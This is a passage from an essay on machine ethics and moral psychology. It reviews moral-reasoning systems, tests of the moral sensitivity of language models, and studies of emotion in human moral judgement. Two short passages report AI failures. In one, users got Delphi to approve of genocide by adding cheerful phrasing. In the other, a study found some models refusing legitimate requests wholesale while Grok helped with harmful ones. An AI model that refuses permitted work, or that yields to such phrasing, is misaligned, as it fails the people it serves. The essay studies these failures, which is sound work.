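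|*A* − *B*| ≤ *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|)

where *k* is a number from 0 to 1. A larger *k* makes the program less sensitive to numbers, and a sacred value raises *k*. In the convoy case *k* goes from 0 to 1, and Dehghani and colleagues report that the scores then count as close. The published formula does not actually give this result, since the scores differ by 1,800 and it allows a gap of at most 900. But the intention is clear. When a sacred value is at stake and the outcomes count as close, the program chooses the option that does not violate the value, so the convoy goes on to the first camp.

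A second part of the program reasons by analogy, comparing the structure of the new case with that of every case it has already solved. The convoy case resembles a choice about whether to move road-safety money from one area, where it saves 50 lives a year, to another, where it could save 200. The program had left that money where it was, so the analogy also favours leaving the convoy alone. If the rules and the analogies disagree, the program follows the rules, whereas a casuist would be more inclined to question the rule.

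Dehghani and colleagues report that MoralDM reproduced the results of two psychological studies and improved as it stored more examples. The program succeeded at predicting people's judgments, but a utilitarian would say it reproduced a mistake that would lead to 900 more deaths. People also supplied most of the morally relevant information, since they listed the sacred values in advance and specified who would die as a result of each choice.

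### Learning from human verdicts

In 2020, *Implementations in Machine Ethics* listed 48 machines that researchers had built or designed in detail to behave ethically. A year later, a group at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million human judgements about short descriptions of everyday situations. Delphi rated helping a friend positively and helping a friend spread fake news negatively. In the group's first report, human assessors accepted up to 92.1 per cent of its judgements, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model without this training.

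Nobody gave Delphi a list of morally relevant features, but its users selected them by typing in a sentence or two that usually contained little else. After the group put Delphi online, people also found that they could get approving answers from it about terrible acts by adding a cheerful phrase, such as genocide if that would make everybody happy. Someone who knows why killing is wrong would not change her mind because of such a phrase. Delphi had apparently learned that words about happiness tend to go with approval, as they do in most of the situations people describe.

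Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare learning from people's moral verdicts with a system that predicts how people answer mathematical questions. If the system predicted perfectly, it would repeat people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. This is a fair warning about training on verdicts, but it is less clear what would count as a mistake in morals, where no proof can settle the matter and human judgement is part of the evidence.

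*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) combines the older method of comparing cases with language models. The models extract nine kinds of component, including roles, obligations, actions and events, from accounts of engineering cases. People had to do this job for SIROCCO. Formal definitions constrain what the models can extract, and the system then searches for precedents. If a model misses that a client hid a safety report, the system may retrieve the wrong precedents, however well it compares them.

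### What most tests leave out

Most tests of language models hardly measure moral sensitivity, the ability to notice unprompted which facts matter morally. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, covers 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. In all but one, models had to give verdicts, and in just under half they also had to give justifications. A third tested in some way whether a model could weigh the relevant features of a case, and only three tested whether it could tell when it needed more information.

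Nearly all the papers gave the models brief stories with the irrelevant details already removed. By the surveyors' count, only one gave a model a raw stream of information. In that 2021 study, software agents played text adventure games in which they could help or harm the characters they met. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of the field, reports that using a language model's moral knowledge to steer the agents reduced their immoral behaviour by 39 per cent without making them worse at the games. This is better evidence of how a system acts than questionnaire answers are, although some moral choices in a game are easy to spot.

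Three-quarters of the papers scored a model by how well its verdicts matched a standard, usually the judgements of experts or of people recruited online. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there may be no single right answer to match. The people whose judgements set the standard may also share a mistake. If such a test had been based on the views of the Chicago doctors whom Oken surveyed in 1961, a model could have passed it by answering that the father should not be told his diagnosis.

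### Six models against people

*Discerning What Matters*, first posted in June 2025 and presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, tested moral sensitivity more directly. The six models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Each had to identify the morally relevant features of a case, give them weights totaling 100, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help.

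The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. Twenty-two people without philosophical training answered the same questions as the models, and the researchers picked the best human answer for each case. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them. No model's answers did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o's did better on four.

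For the second experiment, the researchers chose 12 unpublished cases and used GPT-4o to remove morally loaded language, so that the wording didn't distinguish the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones. They also recruited 12 professional philosophers to answer, and 586 new judges compared the answers. The table shows how well the models identified the relevant features. A positive score means that the judges tended to prefer the model's answer to the non-expert's. The percentage, calculated from the score, is how often they would be expected to prefer it.

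| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | no significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 (56%) | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did significantly worse than people at weighting the features of the new cases. None of the models did worse than people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues infer that earlier tests overestimated the models because the hardest part was already done for them.

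That is plausible, but the effects are small, and besides the buried facts, the two experiments differed in their cases and judges. The published cases may also have been in some of the models' training data. The judges did not agree much. On average, about 73 per cent of them sided with the majority on a given comparison, compared with a little over 60 per cent expected if judges in groups of this size chose at random. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may also have been reacting to style.

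The philosophers did no better than the non-experts on any task. Perhaps philosophical training does not help people see what matters in everyday cases. Or perhaps the judges could not recognise a better answer, which would make their verdicts on the models less informative too.

### Tests of newer models

The same laboratory reached a more favourable result in July 2026. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from the first half of that year, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Each model listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then listed them again after the researchers added a distraction, such as a short emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. A model that can identify the morally relevant features should produce much the same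 list both times.

The researchers compared the lists using software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers and scores how similar two texts are, up to a maximum of 1. They matched each feature with the most similar one on the other list and averaged the scores. Lists for unrelated cases scored about 0.61 on average. Lists for the same case with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. A much smaller model, included to check that the method could detect failure, sometimes scored no better than the 0.61 for unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently didn't change what the list was about.

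But the average can hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists ten facts about the father and then, after reading a sad story, leaves out the fact that he is alone. The score barely drops because the other nine facts still have close matches, even though the missing fact is the main reason to fetch a doctor. The researchers point out that a model could score perfectly by listing the same vague considerations for every case. They did not compare the models with people this time, and they tested GPT-5.4 on cases it had written.

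*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) appears to point the other way. The study took short emotional texts and pictures from psychological databases, excluded any that were extreme or contained a moral lesson, and presented the rest with moral problems. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* reports that these distractors could shift models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. The July study used some of the same stories, but it measured which features the models listed, not what they decided, so both results could be right. After a sad story, a model might still list the father's claim to the truth and his fear, but give more weight to the fear.

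Another dispute concerns *MoReBench* (2025), for which philosophers wrote a detailed checklist of what a good analysis of each dilemma should contain. Leading models' analyses satisfied only about 60 to 75 per cent of these checklists. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* replied that the models had faced a different task from the philosophers. When models wrote checklists instead, they included most of what the philosophers' checklists contained. The paper also found that 44 per cent of the human checklists broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those checklists to meet the requirement raised the models' original scores by 18 points on average.

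But small, old models did almost as well at writing checklists. A version of Llama 3.2 with three billion weights captured 81 per cent of the philosophers' points, while its own analyses of the cases scored 54. So a model can list a consideration as relevant to a kind of case but fail to raise it when it matters, as when the father consults the hospital's assistant without asking for a checklist.

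Both studies also used a language model as the judge. Kilov and colleagues say that having one model judge another's moral sensitivity is like letting students mark each other's homework, because the judge needs the ability being tested. Comparing lists by similarity avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether the lists are right.

In July 2026, Seth Lazar, a philosopher who leads this laboratory, reviewed its work in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* He argues that the ability to reason well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". He co-wrote most of the studies behind this claim, including the one that had been less favourable to the models. He is more doubtful that the models' judgements of different cases fit together.

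Casuistry requires fitting cases together, and Lazar describes a test of something close to this. The researchers wrote series of seven statements in which the benefit of an option steadily increased, for example from curing ten patients to curing ten thousand. They had a model choose between each statement and various unrelated ones. If the model's preferences are coherent, it should choose the option more often as the number of patients rises. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, while a model trained only to predict text scored 10 per cent. The later training clearly helps, but the inconsistency that remains would be worrying in a nurse.

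### Reasons given before and after a verdict

A model's reasons may also depend on whether it gives them before or after its answer. MINT Lab describes a study by Samway and colleagues (2025) that tested more than 50 models on 640 variants of the trolley problem. In the basic version, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one. The researchers sorted the models' reasons into 16 types. The models appealed more often to duties and rights when they reasoned before answering, and more often to consequences when they explained an answer they had already given.

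A language model produces its text in order, so an explanation written after a verdict cannot have caused it. At best, the explanation describes considerations that had already affected the verdict inside the network. Reasoning written before the verdict can affect it, but may not. Researchers can test whether it did by altering the written reasoning and seeing if the verdict changes.

Models may also fail to apply their abstract values to concrete cases. In another study that MINT Lab reviews, Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete wrongs. Abstract values accounted for 17 to 38 per cent of the variation in concrete judgements among people, but only 1 to 10 per cent for the models. Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that models chose truth over loyalty in 93 per cent of dilemmas between the two, yet the leading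 models gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a dilemma only 60 to 80 per cent of the time. These models are now old, and the later results on distractions suggest that wording may matter less than it did, but those tests did not measure whether the gap between principles and cases has closed.

In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, published in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), including May, call for tests of moral competence, not only of moral performance. One obstacle is that a model may imitate moral reasoning from its training text. Another is that a good decision depends on many considerations at once, some of them not moral, whose importance varies with the context. A third is that people around the world who use the same model have different moral views.

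They recommend both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test of the hospital's assistant would try to expose a shortcut, for example by giving it a patient whose record contains the word "cancer" only because his sister had it. A confirmatory test would look for behaviour expected of an assistant that uses the right considerations, such as a different reply when the patient's wife is with him and can explain the result. A model that fails an adversarial test probably relies on something irrelevant. But passing does not show which considerations the model uses, so confirmatory tests are needed too.

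### How developers guide their models

The developers' own documents show how far they expect a model to rely on judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. A business that deploys the model can normally overrule the person using it, but neither can remove certain limits. The Model Spec also contains many short invented conversations, each with a better and a worse reply, and these work rather like paradigm cases.

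The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. For most other matters, Anthropic prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and explains its reasons at length so that the model can apply them in unforeseen situations. It asks Claude not to tell even white lies, but leaves it free to choose what to emphasise and how to put it kindly. An assistant that followed this guidance would not tell the father that his scan was clear, but would still have to judge how much to tell him before the doctor came.

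Lazar thinks developers have to rely on judgement because capable systems will meet too many kinds of situation for any list of rules to cover. He considers Anthropic's approach more open to moral reasoning and OpenAI's more like a legal code, and suspects the difference affects how the models behave. His evidence is a study of requests for help getting around a rule. In some cases the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate and nobody would be harmed, while in others there was good reason to refuse. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. Grok agreed to help with most requests, including many harmful ones. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two kinds, although they refused some requests that deserved help.

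The study shows a failure of judgement in the models that treated all the rules alike. But it only weakly supports Lazar's explanation, because the companies' models differ in many ways besides their written guidance, and Google has not published how it trains Gemini in the same detail. Written guidance is evidence of what the developers want, but tests are needed to find out whether a model has learned to apply it.

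### What a good verdict shows about reasons

Suppose the assistant offers to call the doctor, and every ethicist who reads the exchange approves. The assistant may have made the offer because the father was alone and had a claim to the truth, or because its training text contained many conversations in which a patient mentioned a scan and somebody fetched a doctor. We can't tell which from their approval, even over a thousand similar exchanges, because in ordinary cases the right reason and the familiar pattern lead to the same reply.

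We can learn more about how Delphi judged from its approval of genocide than from its correct answers, because a system that understood why killing is wrong would probably not have given that answer. But not every mistake counts against a system. If the assistant wrongly woke the doctor because it had misread the time, it might still have been responding to the father's need for company.

Good verdicts are therefore stronger evidence when the test cases separate the relevant facts from the details that usually accompany them. Most of the recent tests change something that should not matter and check whether the answer stays the same. Fewer change a fact that should matter and check whether the answer changes in the right direction. A model that gave every patient the same cautious reply would do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. The hospital could conclude that the father's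 situation controlled the assistant's reply only if the assistant passed both kinds, in unfamiliar cases and while doing other work.

A model that passed would show, at least in its behaviour, the sensitivity, recognition and control that Semler describes. If it could also explain its verdicts and apply the explanations to new cases, it would meet much of Hills's test of understanding. This would not persuade Véliz, who thinks a fact can be a reason only for a being that feels.

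## What emotion contributes to human moral judgement

Véliz's view belongs to an old dispute about the role emotion plays in human morality. Suppose a nurse is about to tell the father, falsely, that his scan was clear, but feels a pang of guilt and stops. The pang might be her judgement that the lie is wrong, or it might have led her to that judgement. Or she might already have known that the lie was wrong and needed the pang only to stop her. People who say that morality depends on emotion could mean at least four things.

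- **Constituting:** the emotion is the judgement, or part of it. To think a lie wrong is to feel a certain disapproval of it, or at least to be disposed to feel it.
- **Causing:** emotion produces the judgement, which is a separate state.
- **Directing attention:** emotion makes people notice the facts that matter, and so contributes to moral sensitivity.
- **Motivating:** emotion moves people to act on a judgement they have already made.

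Each role implies something different about a person whose emotions are weak. If emotion constitutes moral judgement, she cannot really judge anything to be wrong, though she may know what other people call wrong. If emotion causes moral judgements, hers should differ from other people's wherever a feeling is normally decisive. If it directs attention, she should overlook morally relevant details but judge normally once somebody points them out. If it only motivates people to act on their judgements, she should judge as others do but behave worse.

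### Hume and Kant on the four roles

Hume thought emotion was necessary for both moral judgement and action. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he argued that moral judgements cannot come from reason alone, because they move people to act and reason alone never does. A woman can work out by reason that her glass contains poison, but she will put it down only if she wants to live. He also argued that however closely we examine a murderer's motives and actions, we will not find the vice until we notice our own disapproval. Hume's interpreters disagree about whether he thought this feeling was the moral judgement itself or only its cause.

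Hume still relied on reason for much of the work of directing attention. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he wrote that people often need a good deal of reasoning to get the facts straight before they can feel the right thing.

Kant denied that emotion constitutes moral judgement or ought to cause it. In his view, a person works out what is right by asking whether everyone could act on the principle they are acting on. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he imagined a kind man whose own troubles have left him with no sympathy for others. The man still helps people in need because he thinks he ought to, and Kant held that his help now has a moral worth it lacked when he enjoyed giving it.

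Kant still thought that recognising a duty produces a feeling of respect for the moral law. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he also advised people not to avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons, because the sympathy they would feel there could help motivate them where the thought of duty alone might not be enough. A visit to a sickroom presumably also shows the visitor what the patients need.

Kant and Hume differ most over whether a moral judgement can motivate action by itself. If the nurse tells a hard truth she would much rather avoid, Kant can say that she acted because she saw it was her duty. Hume can say that she acted from a calm passion, such as a settled dislike of deceit, which people mistake for reason because they hardly feel it. Watching one nurse would not show which of them is right, but psychologists can study people whose emotions are unusually weak, or change people's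 emotions and see whether their judgements change too.

### Greene's brain scans

In the trolley problem, most people would save five people by diverting the trolley so that it kills one person, but not by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge so that his body stops it. Philosophers have struggled to find a principle that explains both answers. Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001) that people answer differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotion than the thought of diverting the trolley.

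In each of two experiments, nine participants judged 60 dilemmas while a scanner recorded changes in blood flow in their brains. Dilemmas such as the footbridge were "personal" because they involved serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from redirecting an existing threat. Keeping the money from a lost wallet was "impersonal", and choosing between a bus and a train was not a moral matter. Several areas that earlier research had linked to emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas than during the others, and some areas linked to working memory were less active.

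A scan cannot show whether an emotion led to a judgement or followed from it, so response times were more important evidence. Participants who approved of a personal harm took longer to answer than those who disapproved, which suggested that they had to overcome a feeling first. *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire, Langdon and colleagues, 2009) showed that this difference was an artefact. Some of the personal dilemmas offered no good reason for the harm, and people's quick rejections of these lowered the average time for disapproval. When the harm would have saved more lives, approval took no longer than disapproval.

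Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted the correction but defended his wider theory that automatic emotional responses lead people to refuse to harm one person to save several, while slower, controlled reasoning leads them to approve of it. Psychologists call the approving judgement utilitarian because it aims at the greatest total benefit. Greene cited a later experiment in which participants judged hard dilemmas while doing a second mental task. The second task slowed their utilitarian judgements but not their refusals.

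That is reasonable evidence that utilitarian judgements need more deliberate thought. It is weaker evidence about emotion, because a quick refusal could come from a familiar rule against killing. The two kinds of dilemma also don't cleanly separate emotional from unemotional judgement. *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?* reports an experiment, with 261 participants in the final analysis, in which reading either kind left people feeling more guilty and hostile than before.

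### Patients with damaged emotions

Studying people with brain damage is a better way to separate cause from consequence. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is important for social emotions. The patients' intelligence was largely intact, but nearly all had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Scenes of mutilation and other pictures that make most people sweat slightly did not have the normal effect on these patients. The researchers compared the patients with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage to other parts of the brain.

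All 30 participants judged 50 scenarios, of which 21 involved personal harm. In eight of these, the harm had little justification, as when a parent abandons a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The patients rejected all eight, as did nearly everyone else. The other 13 were real conflicts, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group of people. In these, the patients' odds of endorsing the harm (the ratio of yes to no answers) were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. The groups did not differ significantly on the impersonal dilemmas.

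Weakening emotion changed the answers, which suggests that emotion influences judgement rather than merely following from it. Other measurements fit this explanation. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people with stronger sweat responses to such dilemmas are less likely to endorse the harm, and that patients with this damage endorse it without that response. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. These patients were more emotionally aroused than the comparison group and less willing to harm one person to save others.

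Ventromedial prefrontal damage may affect more than emotion. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with this damage also tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect intentions. They might find it hard to imagine anything beyond what is in front of them, including the stranger's fear as he falls from the bridge.

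The same kind of patient can also seem too emotional. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. These patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do, although it costs them money. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple explanation based on altered emotional responsiveness is inadequate. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage weakens compassion and guilt but leaves people unable to control their anger when provoked. Researchers had already observed both traits in such patients, so the reply is plausible, but it means that "reduced emotion" is too crude a description of their condition.

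The patients' normal answers matter as much as their unusual ones. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on norms they still knew, such as rules against harming people and in favour of helping as many as possible. This counts against the idea that a moral judgement consists of compassion or guilt. But all six patients had been injured as adults, after learning those norms with their emotions intact. In 1999 Anderson, Bechara and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole, showed little remorse and did badly on tests of moral reasoning. Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that people may need emotions to learn morality, even if they could later apply much of it without them.

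### Haidt's model and the disgust experiments

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave emotion a much larger causal role. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argued that moral judgement usually begins with an intuition, a sudden sense that something is good or bad. The person then looks for reasons to justify the verdict to others. Haidt called this the social intuitionist model because he thought people's reasons seldom change their own minds but can change someone else's by prompting a new intuition. He thought people can also reason their way to a verdict in private, but rarely do.

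One of Jonathan Haidt's examples is a story about a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, who decide to sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. People who heard the story tended to condemn the pair and mention the risk of inbreeding or emotional harm. When an interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many still said it was wrong but could not say why. However, Royzman, Kim and Leeman reported in 2015 that many people doubt that the act would be harmless, so those people do have a reason for condemning it, even if the storyteller tried to rule that reason out.

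An intuition also need not be an emotion. Haidt's intuitions include moral emotions, but an experienced nurse may see at once, without feeling much, that a patient's question cannot wait, as a chess player sees a good move. So evidence that people judge quickly does not show that they judge by feeling.

Experiments on disgust test emotion's effect on moral judgement more directly, because a bad smell can cause disgust when nobody has done anything wrong. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word such as "often". The participants judged wrongdoing more harshly when its description contained the word. Other researchers got similar results with a foul-smelling spray and a filthy desk.

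Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies of whether disgust unrelated to the act being judged makes moral judgements harsher. On average, it did so by 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect. The published studies averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that studies were more likely to be published if they found an effect. Correcting the published results statistically for missing studies lowered their estimate to −0.01.

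One of the most striking results failed when the experiment was repeated. In 2011 Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter drink, a sweet one or water, and reported that the bitter drink made moral judgements harsher by more than one standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, combined 11 repetitions of the experiment with 1,137 participants. The combined effects were much smaller and statistically compatible with zero. In one analysis, judgements were harsher after the bitter drink than after water, but not harsher than after the sweet drink. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports two more large samples, with 1,412 people in total, in which disgust did not directly make judgements harsher.

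These failures seriously weaken the claim that any passing feeling can affect a moral verdict, but they do less to weaken the claim that emotions about the act itself affect judgement. The nurse's sympathy for the father concerns his situation, and it could influence her even if the smell of the ward does not. Still, there is some evidence that beliefs about harm matter more than disgust even when the act itself is disgusting. Landy and Goodwin describe a study in which somebody could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. People's verdicts depended mainly on which option they thought would do less harm, rather than on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. In an experiment in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, people treated going to a crowded festival while ill as more of a moral matter when the description made it sound harmful, but not when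 it made it sound disgusting.

### Psychopathy: knowing what is wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotions, a lack of guilt and empathy, manipulation of others and impulsive behaviour. If emotion constitutes moral judgement, psychopaths should have trouble making genuine moral judgements. If emotion only motivates people to act on their moral judgements, psychopaths may know as well as anyone that an act is wrong but not care.

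James Blair tested this in *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995) by comparing ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He used short stories about children who broke either moral rules, such as not hitting people, or conventional rules, such as not talking in class. Young children already treat the two differently, saying that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would then be all right.

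Blair's psychopaths did not distinguish moral from conventional offences. Surprisingly, they were too strict, saying that even the conventional offences would be wrong with permission. Blair suggested that they wanted to convince the staff that they had reformed. The psychopaths also mentioned victims' suffering less often when they explained why something was wrong. In Blair's view, children normally learn to avoid hurting people because they find others' distress unpleasant, and psychopaths do not learn this because others' distress has little effect on them.

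If Blair's subjects were trying to look good, their answers may not show what they understood. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl therefore removed the incentive to call every act wrong in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 prisoners that exactly half the acts on a list would be wrong even without any rule against them, and asked which ones these were. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how accurately he identified them.

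*Psychopaths and blame* argues that the new test was easier because telling people how many acts belong in each category helps them sort the rest. More intelligent prisoners did better, perhaps because they had noticed how other people use moral words. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but those who scored high on the emotional part, which covers traits such as lack of guilt and empathy, did worse. So the 2012 study undermines Blair's claim that psychopaths cannot tell moral rules from conventions, but their weak emotions may still affect their understanding.

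Other studies suggest that psychopathic traits affect what people do more than what they think is wrong. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) state their result in their title, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. In *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, 32 people rated how wrong everyday harms were, and their ratings had no significant connection with psychopathic traits, though a modest connection could easily go undetected in a sample that small. In an online study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, by contrast, people with more psychopathic traits seemed to differ both in what they personally found acceptable and in what they thought society would accept.

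A philosopher who thinks emotion constitutes moral judgement can also reply that a psychopath who says theft is wrong means only that other people call it wrong. No sorting test can refute this, since he could pass it whether he was making a moral judgement or only reporting other people's. But the philosopher then needs an independent sign that a moral judgement is genuine. If the only sign is that the person feels guilty or refrains from stealing, she has defined moral judgement so that psychopaths cannot make one.

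### Autism: Kennett and Aaltola

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett drew the opposite lesson from psychopathy by comparing it with autism, a developmental condition that affects, among other things, how people communicate and understand one another.

1. If moral agency requires empathy, people with little empathy cannot be moral agents.
2. Psychopaths and many autistic people have little empathy.
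3. Many of these autistic people are nevertheless conscientious moral agents.
4. So moral agency does not require empathy.

Kennett concluded that psychopaths lack a concern to find out what they have reason to do and to do it. They often wreck their own plans as well as other people's lives, which suggests they are careless about reasons in general. By contrast, some autistic people say they think patiently to work out what others need, because they want to treat them properly. Kennett thought this supported Kant against Hume.

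The second premise reflects how psychologists commonly described autism at the time, and it is misleading. Elisa Aaltola disputes it in *Affective empathy as core moral agency* (2014) by distinguishing two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels, and affective empathy is feeling something of it oneself. A swindler needs cognitive empathy to see that a widow is lonely, but affective empathy might stop him from robbing her. Aaltola argues that psychopaths can have cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy, while autistic people may have difficulty with cognitive empathy and still respond strongly once they know that somebody is suffering. If so, affective empathy explains the difference between the two groups, and Kennett's autistic moral agents are not a counterexample to Hume.

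The distinction is a good answer to Kennett's argument as it stands, though autistic people differ too much for either description to fit them all. Difficulty in reading others is also mutual, since people who are not autistic often misread autistic people. Some autistic people report less affective empathy, but this may have more to do with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings that is common among autistic people but not unique to them. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links alexithymia to a greater willingness to sacrifice one person for several. That is a different judgement about a hard case, which many philosophers would defend, rather than an absence of morality.

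The two explanations are hard to separate in the case of Temple Grandin, an autistic scientist whom Kennett discusses. She has described learning social rules by logic, as Kennett would expect. But she also seems to care a great deal about frightened animals, and is best known for designing equipment that keeps cattle from being afraid on the way to slaughter.

Aaltola's reply does not prove that moral agency requires affective empathy. The tired tax inspector can treat a stranger fairly without sharing his feelings, because she cares about fairness. Whether this supports Kant depends on what caring about fairness is. Victoria McGeer has argued that a concern for reasons or for order is itself emotional. If so, Kennett has shown that moral agents can do without one kind of emotion, but not without emotion altogether. Kennett could answer that such a concern comes from recognising reasons,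 as respect does for Kant. Evidence from autistic people cannot settle this, because they have emotions, including guilt and anger at unfairness.

### Which roles the evidence supports

The evidence best supports a role for emotion in motivation. Psychopathic offenders can often tell what is wrong, yet many of them harm people without apparent guilt. It is less clear how much of this is due to missing emotion, since psychopaths are also impulsive. Some emotions may not affect conduct at all. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) reports three experiments with 1,239 participants in which inducing disgust did not make people behave less ethically.

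Emotion also seems to cause some moral judgements, chiefly when people must decide whether to hurt one person badly for the sake of several others, but little evidence suggests that it causes most of them. The brain-damaged patients judged ordinary moral questions normally, and disgust unrelated to the question has little or no effect on people's judgements.

None of these studies shows that emotion constitutes moral judgement. The patients' normal verdicts count against the simplest version of that view but do not refute every version. The patients still had some emotions, and a defender could say that a judgement requires only a disposition to feel, or that people must have felt something when they first learned what "wrong" means. To test these replies, researchers would need someone who had never had any emotions, and they have not found such a person.

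Most of this research barely tests attention, because a written dilemma already contains the facts that matter. In a more helpful study, Mark Dadds and colleagues (2006) found that children with psychopathic traits were poor at recognising fear in photographs of faces, but improved when told to look at the eyes. The children could apparently recognise fear but did not look where it showed. If emotion normally draws people's eyes to a frightened face, a nurse who lacked emotion might walk past the father's bed, even if she would know what to do once told he was afraid.

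## Whether a machine needs emotions, and whether it can have them

Engineers could give the hospital's assistant a camera and train it to recognise a frightened face, so it might notice the father's fear without feeling anything itself. Some philosophers think it still could not be a moral agent, either because it could not grasp why frightening him was wrong or because it would have no motive to spare him. Others think a machine would behave better without emotions, or that it only needs to appear to have them. Most of these arguments rested on the assumption that machines had nothing like an emotion. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models contains internal states that influence its behaviour in some of the ways that emotions influence people's.

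### Rodogno: what "wrong" means

Raffaele Rodogno argues that using the concept of moral wrongness correctly requires understanding when certain emotions are warranted. On this kind of view, called neo-sentimentalism, thinking that a lie is wrong is roughly thinking that the liar ought to feel guilty and that other people would be right to be angry. Someone too tired to feel guilt or anger can still think this, so the view is easier to defend than the claim that the judgement is the feeling itself.

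Rodogno compares wrongness with colour. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but she cannot grasp why certain colours make people feel calm or tired, because that depends on how the colours look. He thinks a being without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what it means for an act to be wrong.

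Semler replies that this demands too much. She points to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but they take it for granted that she already had the concept of red. Semler adds that the blind woman can learn that blue calms people and study what happens in their brains when it does. She might even work out that red suggests anger, because people associate it with blood and fire.

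This seems right about the concept of red, but the blind woman depends on sighted people more than Semler allows. If somebody mixes a shade that nobody has described, she can predict how it will affect people, but she has to ask them to find out whether she was right. A machine without feelings might depend on people in the same way when it encountered a new kind of wrong, and it would then repeat their mistakes. For example, it would have learned from the Chicago doctors of 1961 that doctors need not feel guilty about hiding a diagnosis.

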